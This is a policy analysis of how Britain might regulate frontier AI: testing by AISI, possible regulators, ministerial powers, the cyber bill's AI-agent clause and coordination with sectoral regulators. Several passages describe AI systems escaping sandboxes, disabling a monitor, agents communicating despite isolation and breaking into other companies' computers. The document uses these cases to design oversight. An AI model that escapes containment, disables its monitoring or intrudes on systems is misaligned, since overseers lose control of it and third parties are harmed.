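Suppose Parliament has adopted the split and given AISI a right to test models. The separate regulator can delay a release if a model, with its normal safeguards on, escapes a specified sandbox in more than 1% of attempts. A developer sends AISI a new model two weeks before launch.

On Monday the model escapes in six runs out of 100. If its true escape rate were 1%, the chance of six or more escapes would be about one in 1,900, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. AISI tells the developer and, because the law requires it, alerts the regulator the same day. The regulator orders the developer to preserve its logs.

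On Tuesday the developer objects that AISI set up the sandbox wrongly. AISI takes this seriously, since a faulty set-up has spoiled at least one of its tests before. It corrects the sandbox while the developer's engineers watch, reruns the test on Wednesday and sees four escapes in 100.

On Thursday the regulator's technical staff review both sets of results and hear the developer's side. The regulator then orders a 14-day delay to the release. The developer appeals, and within a week the regulator has to defend its order before a tribunal, with AISI's testers as witnesses.

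A combined body might have issued the order on Wednesday evening, so the split delayed it by about a day. That delay would be acceptable for a model that nobody outside the company was using yet. If the model's agents were already breaking into other companies' computers, the regulator should be able to issue the order on Monday's alert alone and cancel it if the second test cleared the model.

The table shows one way to divide the evidence.

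| Evidence | What the regulator sees | What the tribunal sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's results, set-up and logs | Everything | Everything, in private if necessary | A summary that would not help an attacker |
| What engineers told AISI in confidence | Only signs of immediate danger or deliberate deception | Only what a judge orders AISI to disclose | Nothing |
| The developer's own records | Whatever it demands in an information notice | Whatever either side relies on | Only what appears in the judgment |

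The regulator could still learn the facts behind the engineers' remarks if the remarks themselves were protected. If an engineer says that the model once disabled its monitor, AISI can test whether it does so again, and the regulator would receive the result.

The developer should see the evidence against it too, but this is difficult when a test uses secret knowledge about weapons. British courts sometimes deal with secret evidence by appointing a security-cleared lawyer to represent the person who cannot see it. The tribunal could do the same, although a developer would understandably object to delaying a launch because of evidence its scientists could not check.

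AISI and the regulator will sometimes disagree. If AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the regulator allows its release, the regulator should have to give written reasons before the launch. AISI should be free to publish its finding, and that freedom would need protection in law because AISI sits in the prime minister's office. AISI would then be accountable for the quality of the test and the regulator for the decision, so MPs would know whom to question if the model did harm.

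The regulator might also want to stop a model that AISI considers acceptable, perhaps because a whistleblower has given it a document that AISI has not seen. It should be able to do so, but should have to show the tribunal AISI's assessment alongside its own evidence. If it only had a different reading of the same test, it would probably lose.

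## Which other bodies could hold the powers?

If AISI keeps to testing, Parliament has to give someone else the power to issue orders. It could create a regulator for frontier developers, a regulator for AI of every kind, or an authority to coordinate the existing regulators. It could also add a duty to a body such as Ofcom, or give the powers to a minister. In early December 2026, only the ministerial option had a government clause before Parliament, in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and that clause covers a small part of these powers.

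### A regulator for frontier developers only

An Act of Parliament would create this body, give it a board and its own legal personality, and list its powers over the developers it covers. Ritchie and colleagues proposed such a regulator in 2025, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants one separate from AISI.

Ritchie and colleagues want the regulator to be "principles-based", meaning that the law states the result a developer must achieve and leaves the method open. Financial regulation works partly this way. The FCA requires firms to treat customers fairly and gradually clarifies what fairness involves through its guidance and decisions, although it also has many detailed rules.

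For frontier AI, a principle might require a developer to keep its agents under control during tests, while a detailed rule might require it to run each agent in a separate sandbox with no internet access. Under the principle, the developer would explain in writing how it keeps control, and the regulator would say whether it was persuaded. The regulator would also publish guidance on current good practice, which it could update when methods changed without waiting for a new Act.

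In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. A company could follow a rule about isolation exactly and still have this happen, because whoever wrote the rule had not thought of that gap. The company would still have breached the principle of isolation, but it could reply that no developer knew how to prevent this at the time. The regulator would then have to decide what a careful developer should have known, which officials can do only if they understand the field nearly as well as the company does. Regulating by principles therefore leaves less work for Parliament and more for the regulator's staff.

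A narrow remit makes this more feasible. With perhaps two dozen developers to register and fewer than ten to supervise closely, the regulator could give each major company a team that knew its models and managers. Britain took a similar approach to another new science with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which has licensed fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991 and does not regulate other healthcare.

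The same body shows the risk of being small. In 2010 ministers proposed to abolish it and share its work among larger regulators, and they took more than two years to drop the idea. A frontier regulator would have few supporters outside its own field, and it would deal with the same handful of companies every week. If its officials came to adopt those companies' views, they would have no colleagues regulating other industries to point this out.

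A boundary around the most advanced models would also exclude some dangerous ones. Ritchie and colleagues treat biological design tools, often specialised models that help scientists design proteins or other biological material, as a separate problem that needs its own defences. They also want the law on discrimination, copyright and AI agents updated. Their regulator is one part of a larger programme and would not help someone wrongly refused a job by ordinary software.

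### A regulator for AI across the economy

People in that position are the main concern of the groups that want a much broader body. On 17 November 2026, representatives of ten organisations, including JUSTICE, Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, wrote to Burnham asking for an AI bill based on human rights. The bill would place duties on everyone from developer to deployer, ban uses of AI incompatible with human rights, and guarantee an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold organisations to account. It would contain no exemptions that weakened those protections.

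The organisations were building on the September report of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which recommended an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee based its case mainly on three rights: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data, and an effective remedy when something goes wrong. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had not appeared when the organisations wrote three days later.

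A renter might be refused a flat because the landlord's software gave her a low score. She may have a complaint about her data for the ICO and a discrimination claim for a court, but be unable to tell which is stronger because the landlord bought the software and can't explain it. The Human Rights Act generally binds only public authorities, so it may not help her against a private landlord. An economy-wide regulator could take the complaint, question both the landlord and the supplier, and check whether other people had been refused homes because of the same software.

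Little of today's law applies before an AI system goes into use, as a hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights showed on 25 February 2026. According to the uncorrected transcript of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block a system over serious risks before release. He pointed to the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decisions. In most other areas, he said, regulators assess compliance after release, and AISI's work with developers provides the scrutiny beforehand. But AISI tests only a few of the most advanced models, so its work does not provide that scrutiny for tenant-scoring software.

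Narayan objected to broad AI regulation because he thought the law should not depend on the technique used. He told the committee that a company has the same liabilities whether it uses AI or an older statistical method. Dame Chi Onwurah, who then chaired the Commons science committee, accepted that the technology might not be radically new but said its impacts are.

Narayan's argument is stronger in the landlord's case. A simple spreadsheet formula can discriminate as badly as a neural network, but an AI regulator would have no remit over the spreadsheet. Landlords could avoid the regulator by buying simpler software, and lawyers would spend a lot of time arguing over whether a given product counts as AI. Stronger equality law would protect the tenant whichever tool the landlord used. Onwurah's argument carries more weight where AI can do something a spreadsheet can't, such as generate a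 convincing fake video of a real person.

Scale is another difficulty. Suppose 200,000 British organisations use AI to make decisions about people, and the regulator has 500 inspectors who can each examine ten organisations a year. It would inspect each organisation about once every 40 years. The regulator would have to rely on complaints and pick its targets, as the ICO does, and it would divide its attention between frontier developers and thousands of recruiters, landlords and lenders. A danger inside a laboratory would generate no complaints, because complaints come from people who know that something has happened to them.

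### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a body that would supervise the existing regulators' approach to AI without replacing them. He introduced a private member's bill to create it in November 2023. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. Such bills seldom become law without government support, which this one has not had. Holmes was still arguing for the proposal on 4 June 2026, when he opened the Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament.

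Clause 1 of the first version of the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would require the Secretary of State to create the AI Authority by regulations. Much of its work would concern other regulators. It would ensure that they take account of AI and that their approaches align, look for gaps between their responsibilities, and coordinate a review of whether existing laws on matters such as product safety, privacy and consumer protection are fit for AI.

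The Authority would also monitor risks across the economy and look ahead to new technology. It would support schemes in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, accredit independent auditors, educate businesses and the public, and promote rules that are compatible with other countries'. It would also evaluate how well the whole system was working, including whether regulators were putting the bill's principles into practice. Those principles start from the five in the 2023 white paper, so the bill would give those five some of the legal force they lack. In *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025), Lord Chris Holmes relies on this evaluating role when he argues that the Authority could help with harmful content that social media algorithms spread.

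The bill is attractive because it would address fragmentation at modest cost, without taking anything away from bodies that know their own fields. As early as 2021, the government's AI strategy listed contradictory approaches across sectors and overlapping mandates among the drawbacks of relying on existing regulators, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. If an authority had to publish a list of the gaps, ministers would find it harder to say that the system was complete.

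But the bill gives the Authority little power to "ensure" what clause 1 requires. The Authority could not direct the FCA or Ofcom, so if either disagreed with it, it could only argue and publish. Nor could it order a developer to run a safety test, fix a model, delay a release or suspend internal use. Other clauses would have ministers require companies that train AI to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they used, and businesses that develop or use AI to admit accredited auditors. Ministers could set fines for breaches of those duties through regulations. The Authority might learn a great deal about copyright and company procedures this way. But if it learned that a model had escaped a sandbox, it would have to find another body with the power to act, and no such body exists for a model still in the laboratory.

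### Ofcom with a new duty

Parliament could add frontier AI to an existing regulator's duties instead of creating a new body, as it did with Ofcom and online harms. The government proposed a new regulator for online harms in April 2019, but within two years it had decided to give the job to Ofcom. Ministers of both main parties have also preferred to rely on existing regulators for AI, so they would be likely to favour this option if they ever decided to legislate.

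Ofcom has much of what a new body would spend years acquiring: an independent board, investigators, lawyers who have defended information notices in the High Court, and experience of dealing with large American companies. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI coordinates with Ofcom and often speaks to its staff. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also give Ofcom an operational role in regulating data centres, where developers train and run their models.

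The history of online safety regulation suggests that choosing Ofcom would save less time than expected. Nearly six years passed between the 2019 proposal and the first enforceable duties in March 2025. Parliament took most of that time to settle what the duties should be, and Ofcom took much of the rest to write its codes. Both jobs would still have to be done for AI. Ofcom would also have to hire people who can tell whether a safety case is sound, and AISI, the developers and any new regulator would be trying to hire the same people.

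Ofcom's work is already growing in other directions. An MP examining the cyber bill on 3 February 2026 asked Ofcom's Natalie Black how it was preparing for a significantly larger role, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)*. A chief executive responsible for broadband, broadcasting, post, child safety and data centres might reasonably treat frontier AI as a lower priority until something goes badly wrong.

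Ofcom is also already in dispute with some of the companies it would regulate. Google, Meta and xAI each develop models and belong to groups that run services covered by the Online Safety Act. Ofcom would know these companies well, but Meta and X are already fighting it in court over other matters, and its familiarity with them probably wouldn't make them more forthcoming about their models. American politicians who regard Ofcom as a censor would be quick to call an AI order censorship, even if it only required a developer to isolate a test network. A new regulator with no powers over speech would find that charge easier to answer. Since 2024, Ofcom has also had a legal duty to consider economic growth in much of its work. This needn't prevent it from stopping a dangerous model, but the developer's lawyers could cite the duty when contesting the decision.

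Another existing regulator might suit the work better. The HSE has long experience of safety cases in the offshore oil industry and regularly uses prohibition notices to stop dangerous activity. A frontier regulator would do similar work. But the HSE knows little about AI, and its field is the workplace. The ICO already deals with ten large developers, but it would have to handle catastrophic risk alongside the public's complaints about personal data.

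### Powers held by a minister

Parliament can let a minister make regulations, which are laws that both Houses can usually approve or reject but not amend. It can also let a minister give directions to particular companies. In October 2022, for example, the culture secretary ordered 35 telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Huawei did not have to agree, because the order bound the telecoms companies, which could not leave Britain.

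Some peers want a much faster power for AI, which would let the government shut down dangerous systems in an emergency. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reports that they see it as a "vital safety net". Ministers are well placed to hold this power because no regulator's board could act as quickly with as much information. They see secret intelligence, can call on the police and the security agencies, and have to explain themselves to MPs afterwards.

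*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) covers the objection that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. This dependence limits the switch, because a British minister can cut off British users of a model that runs in Virginia but cannot turn the model off. If hospitals and banks rely on the model, the order might quickly do more damage than the danger it was meant to prevent. A kill switch would therefore need plans for running essential services without the model.

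Ministers can also be given the power to decide who or what the law covers. The *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would require the Secretary of State to specify abilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. The draft names four: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. Regulations are easier to update than an Act, but a minister under pressure from industry could define each ability so narrowly that no model on the market had it.

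That pressure is the main weakness of ministerial powers. Narayan answers partly to the business department, which is trying to attract AI investment, and ministers spent part of the autumn negotiating with developers and the White House for AISI's access. A minister deciding whether to suspend an American company's model would be thinking about jobs, trade and access to the next model as well as safety. Those are legitimate concerns for a government, but they are also a reason for someone else to look at the evidence first.

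It is also unclear which minister should hold the powers. Burnham's reorganisation put AI policy in the new central office and cyber security in the culture department, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports concern that the split could slow the cyber bill and make it less focused. British statutes normally give powers to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one, so a prime minister can move the powers between departments almost as easily as Burnham moved AISI.

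### The AI agent clause

In October, the government decided to legislate on AI agents and chose ministers to hold the powers. It used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. These regulations require operators of essential services (energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure) and some digital companies to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. Existing regulators enforce the regulations in their own sectors.

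Narayan told MPs on 12 October that the government was considering how the regime could deal with "AI cyber and loss of control risks". He gave three examples: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and investigating AI incidents so that others can learn from them. He promised to discuss proposals with the operators who would have to carry them out. The government tabled its clause on 19 October, and the Lords added it to the Bill on 26 October.

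The clause lets ministers make regulations later but does not itself require companies to do anything. Ministers will consult industry on the regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The clause's stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith, who criticised the clause in UnHerd two days before the Lords debate, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion. She says regulations could let officials inspect AI companies and test their systems, require developers to test their own models, and penalise those that refuse.

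These are several of the powers a frontier regulator would need, but the regulations would have to supply nearly all the detail, including which incidents count, what a near miss is, how a developer should test an agent, and which body would carry out an inspection.

For incident reporting, ministers could build on rules already in the Bill. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes an initial notice within 24 hours of learning about an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, both sent to the National Cyber Security Centre. The Bill also covers significant incidents that compromise a system without interrupting the service, which could include an AI agent getting into a water company's network without disrupting the water supply.

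Officials may not be free to share everything they learn with other countries. Telecompaper reports that the government also moved to limit international information sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That would allow sharing with the EU and the United States but exclude China, with which the head of MI6 wants to discuss incident reporting.

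### Does the clause reach foreign developers?

Smith thinks the clause reaches developers anywhere in the world because the Bill includes a power to designate "critical suppliers", which a UK government factsheet describes as the most important suppliers to essential and digital services. Smith thinks this power could cover a developer whose model an essential service uses, even if the model is open-weight.

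The government says the clause is not a general framework for regulating AI, which fits how ministers have described the whole regime. At the Bill's second reading in the Commons on 6 January 2026, the minister said "we regulate only where we must" and called the regulations a targeted measure to protect essential services, according to Westminster Brief. The government's statement also fits Narayan's answer to MPs in November 2025 that most AI, including agents, should be regulated at the point of use, because a power station that runs an AI agent is a point of use.

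The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because Smith is mostly writing about where a company is based, while the government is mostly writing about what the rules are for. Smith is right that a company isn't exempt just because it is foreign. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the Bill covers data centres and the other organisations it newly regulates if they provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. A law about essential services would make little sense if it exempted foreign suppliers. But a developer, wherever it is based, still needs some connection to those services before there is a reason to apply the regime to it.

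Which developers the regime can cover as critical suppliers will depend on how direct their connection to a regulated organisation must be. As introduced, the Bill let a regulator designate a supplier only if it supplied a regulated organisation directly, and if problems with its systems could disrupt the service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to help control its pumps. If it rents the model from a developer in California, the developer is a direct supplier and might be designated. If it gets the same model through a cloud company, the cloud company is the direct supplier. If it downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer's website, it is unclear whether anyone counts as the supplier, so Smith's broadest example is the most doubtful.

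A frontier developer with no customers in essential services would probably remain outside the regime however dangerous its models were, as would a new laboratory that had released nothing. The position is less clear for a developer that a regulator had designated because of its sales to power stations, and whose agents then escaped from an unrelated test. If regulations required the developer to report that escape, as a warning of what its agents could do elsewhere, the clause would give Britain a modest version of incident reporting for frontier AI. If they covered only the systems it supplies to the power stations, an event like the July break-in at Hugging Face would still be outside British law unless it affected an essential service.

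In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones wanted AISI, rather than ministers, to hold these powers. He proposed a clause on AISI's "standards, inspection and enforcement powers", which appears in the amendments for the Bill's committee stage in September, published by the UK Parliament. It would have put AISI in charge of inspections as well as testing, whereas the government's clause lets ministers decide who carries out inspections.

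Smith also complains that Parliament had little time to examine the clause, and the dates support this. The official record in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers, which check whether bills give ministers too much discretion, reported on the Bill in July. The clause did not exist until October, and it was added to the Bill a week after it appeared on the order paper. When ministers bring the regulations forward, MPs and peers will be able to debate them but probably not change the wording.

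The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. A week before the Commons debate, the Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and ensure that regulators have the resources to enforce it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Broader regulations on AI agents would add to the work of regulators that, in the peers' view, may already be short of resources.

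### The options compared

The table compares the five options with AISI. The speed column gives rough estimates of the time from a bill's introduction to the first binding order. These allow at least a year for Parliament, since the cyber bill was still unfinished after almost 13 months, and longer where a body has to recruit staff or write codes. The aims column lists what might distract each body from supervising developers.

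| Body | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Coverage | Conflict of aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI with legal powers | One to two years | Strong in testing, little in enforcement | Weak while it sits in the prime minister's office | Frontier models | Would judge its own tests and could lose developers' candour |
| Frontier regulator | Two to three years | Could become deep, but starts from nothing | Potentially strong, though a small body is easier to abolish | Frontier developers, including training and internal use | Few, apart from growing too close to a handful of companies |
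| Economy-wide regulator | Three to five years | Broad, and thin on frontier models | Potentially strong | Developers and deployers of every kind | Everyday complaints compete with rare catastrophic risks |
| Lord Holmes's AI Authority | One to two years to open, with no stop orders to give | In coordination and policy more than testing | Moderate, because ministers would set it up by regulations | The whole economy, mostly through other regulators | Promotes innovation as well as monitoring risk |
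| Ofcom with a new duty | Two to three years | Strong in enforcement, weak in frontier AI | Strong | Whatever Parliament adds to its remit | Online safety, telecoms, broadcasting and economic growth |
| A minister | Months after the cyber bill passes for essential services; one to two years for wider powers | Depends on AISI and the security agencies | None | Essential services and their suppliers under the cyber bill; potentially any developer under a new Act | Investment, trade and relations with Washington |

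## How would the regulator divide work with sectoral regulators?

Banks, hospitals and websites that use foundation models already have a regulator, so the simplest way to divide the work is by stage. The new regulator would supervise how developers train, test, release and update models, and sectoral regulators would supervise how deployers use them.

When it is unclear which regulator should act, officials could ask who can fix the problem. The FCA should deal with a bank whose poor instructions make its AI assistant mislead customers, and the foundation model regulator should deal with a developer whose model is faulty. The FCA would still judge how much the fault harmed customers and what the bank owes them.

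### Where the line blurs

Suppose a hospital trust downloads an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters and retrains it on 100 million tokens of its own clinical notes. By the earlier formula, this takes 2.4 × 10^20 operations, about 1/150,000 of the compute used for the original training if the developer used 15 trillion tokens. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so the trust would remain a deployer.

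That seems right for a tool that summarises notes, because people who know hospitals are best placed to judge it. But an equally small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards. If the trust then published its version, it should answer to the regulator for releasing a model without safeguards.

A developer may also be a deployer, for example if it offers patients an app that suggests diagnoses or borrowers an agent that arranges loans. It would answer to the foundation model regulator for the model and to the MHRA or the FCA for the service, and their demands could conflict. The foundation model regulator might want a security fix installed immediately, while the MHRA might first want evidence that the altered model still diagnoses correctly.

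*AI regulation in the UK*, a survey of regulators' work by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes MHRA work on "change control plans", which cover how a manufacturer will manage updates to a product already on sale. Such a plan could allow urgent fixes and require the checks soon afterwards. It would help less if the product were built on another company's model, because the manufacturer might not know when the developer was about to change the model.

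### Ways to handle the overlap

The least formal option is a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement about who will do what and when officials will talk to each other. Two regulators can sign one without going to Parliament, but neither can enforce it. The CMA's agreement with Ofcom, *Ofcom MoU*, states that it is not intended to have legal effect.

A memorandum of understanding between regulators cannot override a legal duty of confidence. For example, FCA staff can commit a crime by passing on a firm's confidential information unless the law provides an exception, known as a gateway. An AI Act would need gateways in both directions, so that the regulator could show the MHRA a developer's test results and the MHRA could send the regulator reports from hospitals. The Act should also limit how the recipient may use the information, so that developers have less reason to be guarded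 with the regulator.

A duty to consult requires a regulator to ask others for their views before it acts. For instance, Ofcom has to consult the ICO when it drafts its online safety codes. Consultation suits codes because they take months to write anyway, but before an urgent order it might have to be as brief as a phone call.

Regulators can also agree on a lead for each case, which runs the investigation and deals with the company while the others contribute evidence and expertise. This saves the company from explaining itself several times, but the lead may neglect issues outside its field. The others therefore need to see its draft decisions in time to object.

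Parliament can go further and give several regulators the same powers. The regulators then need rules for deciding which of them will use those powers in each case, and a way to settle disputes.

### How regulators share competition powers

British competition law has rules for dividing work between regulators. The CMA enforces the bans on anti-competitive agreements and on abuse of a dominant market position across the whole economy. Eight sector regulators, including Ofcom, the FCA and the energy regulator Ofgem, can enforce the same bans in their own sectors.

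*The Competition Act 1998 (Concurrency) Regulations 2014* set out how the CMA and sectoral regulators allocate competition cases. A regulator that wants to investigate must write to any other regulator that may have jurisdiction, and they must agree who will take the case. If they cannot agree within a reasonable time, the CMA gives notice that it will decide. The others have five working days to comment, and the CMA must decide within ten working days of the notice and give its reasons. It can assign the case to itself if that would better promote competition for consumers' benefit.

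Once the regulators have settled which of them will handle a case, only that regulator may use its competition powers in it, unless it later transfers the case. It must share drafts of its main decisions with the others. The CMA can take a case from a sector regulator until that regulator formally sets out its provisional findings. According to the CMA's *Review of the competition concurrency arrangements* (2024), the CMA had never done so, because discussion had always resolved the differences.

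The regulators rarely use these powers. The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) records that only two of the eight used their enforcement powers in the year to March 2026. Together with the CMA, they opened four investigations in the regulated sectors. No case that year ended in a finding that a company had broken the law, although one closed after a gas network promised to change its practices. In the decade covered by the 2024 review, the eight regulators made eight such findings. Northern Ireland's utility regulator had not brought a case.

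Critics told the CMA that sector regulators have other priorities, depend on good relations with the firms they supervise, and are unfamiliar with competition cases. Even Ofgem, with about 1,500 staff, said it had struggled to recruit people with the right skills and had decided to train its own. A regulator that seldom uses a power tends to lose the people who know how to use it, which makes the next case harder to start.

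The CMA nevertheless concluded that there is probably more enforcement when it shares the powers than there would be if it held them alone. Sector regulators had made only two findings in the ten years before the 2014 reforms. The conclusion deserves some weight because the CMA was arguing against having sole control. It also pointed out that the FCA had sent 59 letters since 2015 asking firms to address particular concerns, and that many of its letters had changed firms' behaviour faster than an investigation would have. In the year to March 2026, however, no regulator sent a warning or advisory letter in these sectors.

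For foundation models, this record is a good argument against letting every sectoral regulator test models and give orders to developers. Few could keep a team able to do it. The allocation procedure is worth copying, but it would have to be faster. In competition law, no regulator may start a formal investigation until the regulators concerned have agreed who will run it or the CMA has decided. A two-week delay may do little harm in the case of a long-running cartel, but it could do serious harm if an AI agent is out of control in a hospital network. An AI Act could require a decision on who will lead within 24 hours and let each regulator take urgent steps in its own field in the meantime.

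In January 2026, ministers proposed a clearer division of work in competition policy. Sector regulators would no longer refer markets to the CMA for in-depth investigation, but would recommend that it review them. They could then, by agreement, monitor and enforce the CMA's remedies. An AI regulator and the FCA could divide their work in a similar way. The AI regulator could order a developer to repair a model, and the FCA could check that banks had adopted the repaired version.

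### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Four of the regulators most involved with AI, the CMA, the ICO, Ofcom and the FCA, can already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body that dates from 2020, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) describes a core team of 16, with Ofcom providing much of the back-office support. The forum's members provide most of its resources, and extra grants pay for some projects. In September 2025 it received £800,000 to build an online library of digital regulation, according to the DRCF's *News & Events* page.

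The DRCF has no statutory powers, so it cannot make its members share documents, settle disputes between them or give orders to companies. The MHRA, the HSE and the EHRC are not members, so a fault that affected both a hospital and a bank would involve at least one regulator from outside the forum.

Its best-known experiment was the AI and Digital Hub, which opened in April 2024 as a 12-month pilot. Companies could ask a question that crossed the four regulators' fields and get free, informal advice from all of them. The hub helped 17 organisations, according to the annual report. In 2023, ministers had announced more than £2 million for the pilot. If the hub spent £2 million, that is about £118,000 per organisation, although it also published anonymised case studies for others to use.

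Hersey (2025), in *UK plans improved hub for AI regulation advice following pilot*, reported that participation in the pilot was limited but that companies gained a better understanding of the rules. The DRCF, in its own account of the lessons, mentions a gap between innovators' expectations and the regulators' internal sign-off procedures. If approvals can be an obstacle even to informal advice, regulators should agree on their procedures for urgent orders well before they need them.

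The DRCF's recent work has focused on AI agents. An agent that finds someone a mortgage, for example, handles personal data and may also give financial advice. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises a March 2026 DRCF paper that describes how these agents can fall under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once. In April the DRCF (2026) reported that firms wanted consistent expectations from the four regulators and worried about relying on a few model providers.

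For 2026/27, the DRCF (2026) plans research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of measures for managing those risks, and a Research Lab to coordinate its members' research. This work should help the members regulate AI products more consistently, but it will not give them access to developers' tests.

### The central functions and the AI Growth Lab

The 2023 white paper recognised that separate regulators would need central support. It promised a set of "central functions": monitoring how well the system worked, assessing risks across the economy, watching for new ones, supporting innovators, educating businesses and the public, and keeping British rules compatible with those abroad. The government would carry them out at first.

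Ministers gave the work to a team in DSIT and asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. Many did, including the MHRA and the CMA. The DRCF's hub provided some of the support for innovators. Ministers also planned to consult on a register of AI risks across the economy, but they do not appear to have published one.

The central functions never gained a legal basis, and political priorities changed. Bird & Bird notes that the white paper expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, whereas Labour's January 2025 action plan encouraged them to promote innovation. The firm adds that the spread of foundation models across every sector matters less if regulators are mainly promoting AI. After Burnham's reorganisation in July 2026, it became even less clear which minister was responsible for coordinating the regulators.

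Labour's main new proposal for joint work is the AI Growth Lab. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that opened in October, described a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision. The lab would cover the whole economy and relax particular rules that hinder AI products, subject to safeguards. RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab* explains that the government was considering either running one central lab itself or having regulators lead several labs.

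Relaxing the rules will probably require an Act of Parliament. In a Lords exchange in March 2026, printed in Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*, the minister said the government intended to legislate, and a peer said the lab would need primary legislation.

Meanwhile, the government has launched an advisory version. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026), published on 8 June, names three legal regulators and the ICO as the lab's advisers. Applications opened on 3 August. According to Find Grant's *AI Growth Lab* (2026), participants receive no funding, approval or "safe harbour", so a regulator could still penalise them for breaking its rules. Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government's first AI Growth Lab* reported plans to extend the scheme to other sectors later in the year.

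The lab could show regulators where their rules conflict, but it deals with products and their uses rather than the models underneath them. If Parliament lets the lab relax rules, its staff should have to ask the AI regulator about known faults in the underlying model before it does so. Otherwise the lab might suspend a safeguard while the regulator was investigating the model's developer.

### A fault in a hospital and a bank

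Suppose Parliament has created the regulator and divided the work by stage. A hospital uses a tool, registered as a medical device, to summarise patients' medication charts. A British software company built the tool on a developer's model. The developer then updates the model, which begins to ignore units in table headings. A pharmacist notices that a summary gives a patient's thyroid drug as 100 milligrams instead of 100 micrograms, a thousand times the right dose.

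A bank uses the same model to summarise the accounts of small firms that want loans. The headings in the accounts state that the figures are in thousands of pounds, but the summaries now show a profit of £450,000 as £450.

The hospital stops using the tool and tells the software company and the MHRA. The software company runs some old charts through the tool, finds that the errors began with the update and alerts the developer. The MHRA sends this evidence to the regulator the same day, through a gateway in the Act. The bank still doesn't know about the problem, because neither the hospital nor the software company knows that the bank uses the same model.

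The regulator takes the lead on the model. It demands the tests the developer ran before the update and a list of its British business customers, and asks AISI to reproduce the fault. It also alerts the FCA and orders the developer to warn every customer. Cloud companies have to pass the warning on, since the developer may not know who uses its model through them. Meanwhile, the MHRA finds out whether any patient received the wrong dose, and the FCA tells lenders to check their recent decisions.

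Restoring the previous version of the model would fix the fault, but the regulator learns from consulting the FCA that the update also closed a weakness that had let fraudsters extract customers' details from the bank's assistant. The regulator therefore orders the developer to offer the old version to the software company for use in hospitals, where the tool has no contact with the public. The bank keeps the new version but stops using it on tables until the developer has fixed it.

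The MHRA then decides when the medical tool can return to use, and the FCA makes the bank reconsider the loans it wrongly refused. The regulator can fine the developer if it failed to test the update properly. The table compares this with what could happen under the law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Task | With the regulator | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the hospital's report | MHRA, which must alert the regulator | MHRA, with no model regulator to alert |
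| Investigate the model | Regulator, with AISI's help | No body with a general power to do so; the ICO could ask about personal data |
| Order the developer to repair it | Regulator, after consulting the MHRA and FCA | Nobody, unless the fault breaks a law that an existing regulator enforces |
| Warn other users | Developer, on the regulator's orders; sectoral regulators repeat the warning | Developer, if it chooses or its contracts require it |
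| Deal with patients and borrowers | MHRA and FCA | MHRA and FCA |

The developer of an open-weight model could publish a repaired version but could not recall the faulty one. The MHRA and the FCA would therefore have to send a general warning and ask each organisation to check which version it was running.

### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

If the hospital were in Glasgow, the MHRA would still handle the faulty device, because its remit covers the whole UK. But the Scottish government runs the health service there, and a Scottish body inspects it. The Welsh and Northern Irish governments have similar responsibilities. The regulator would therefore need contacts in four health services to make sure a warning reached every hospital.

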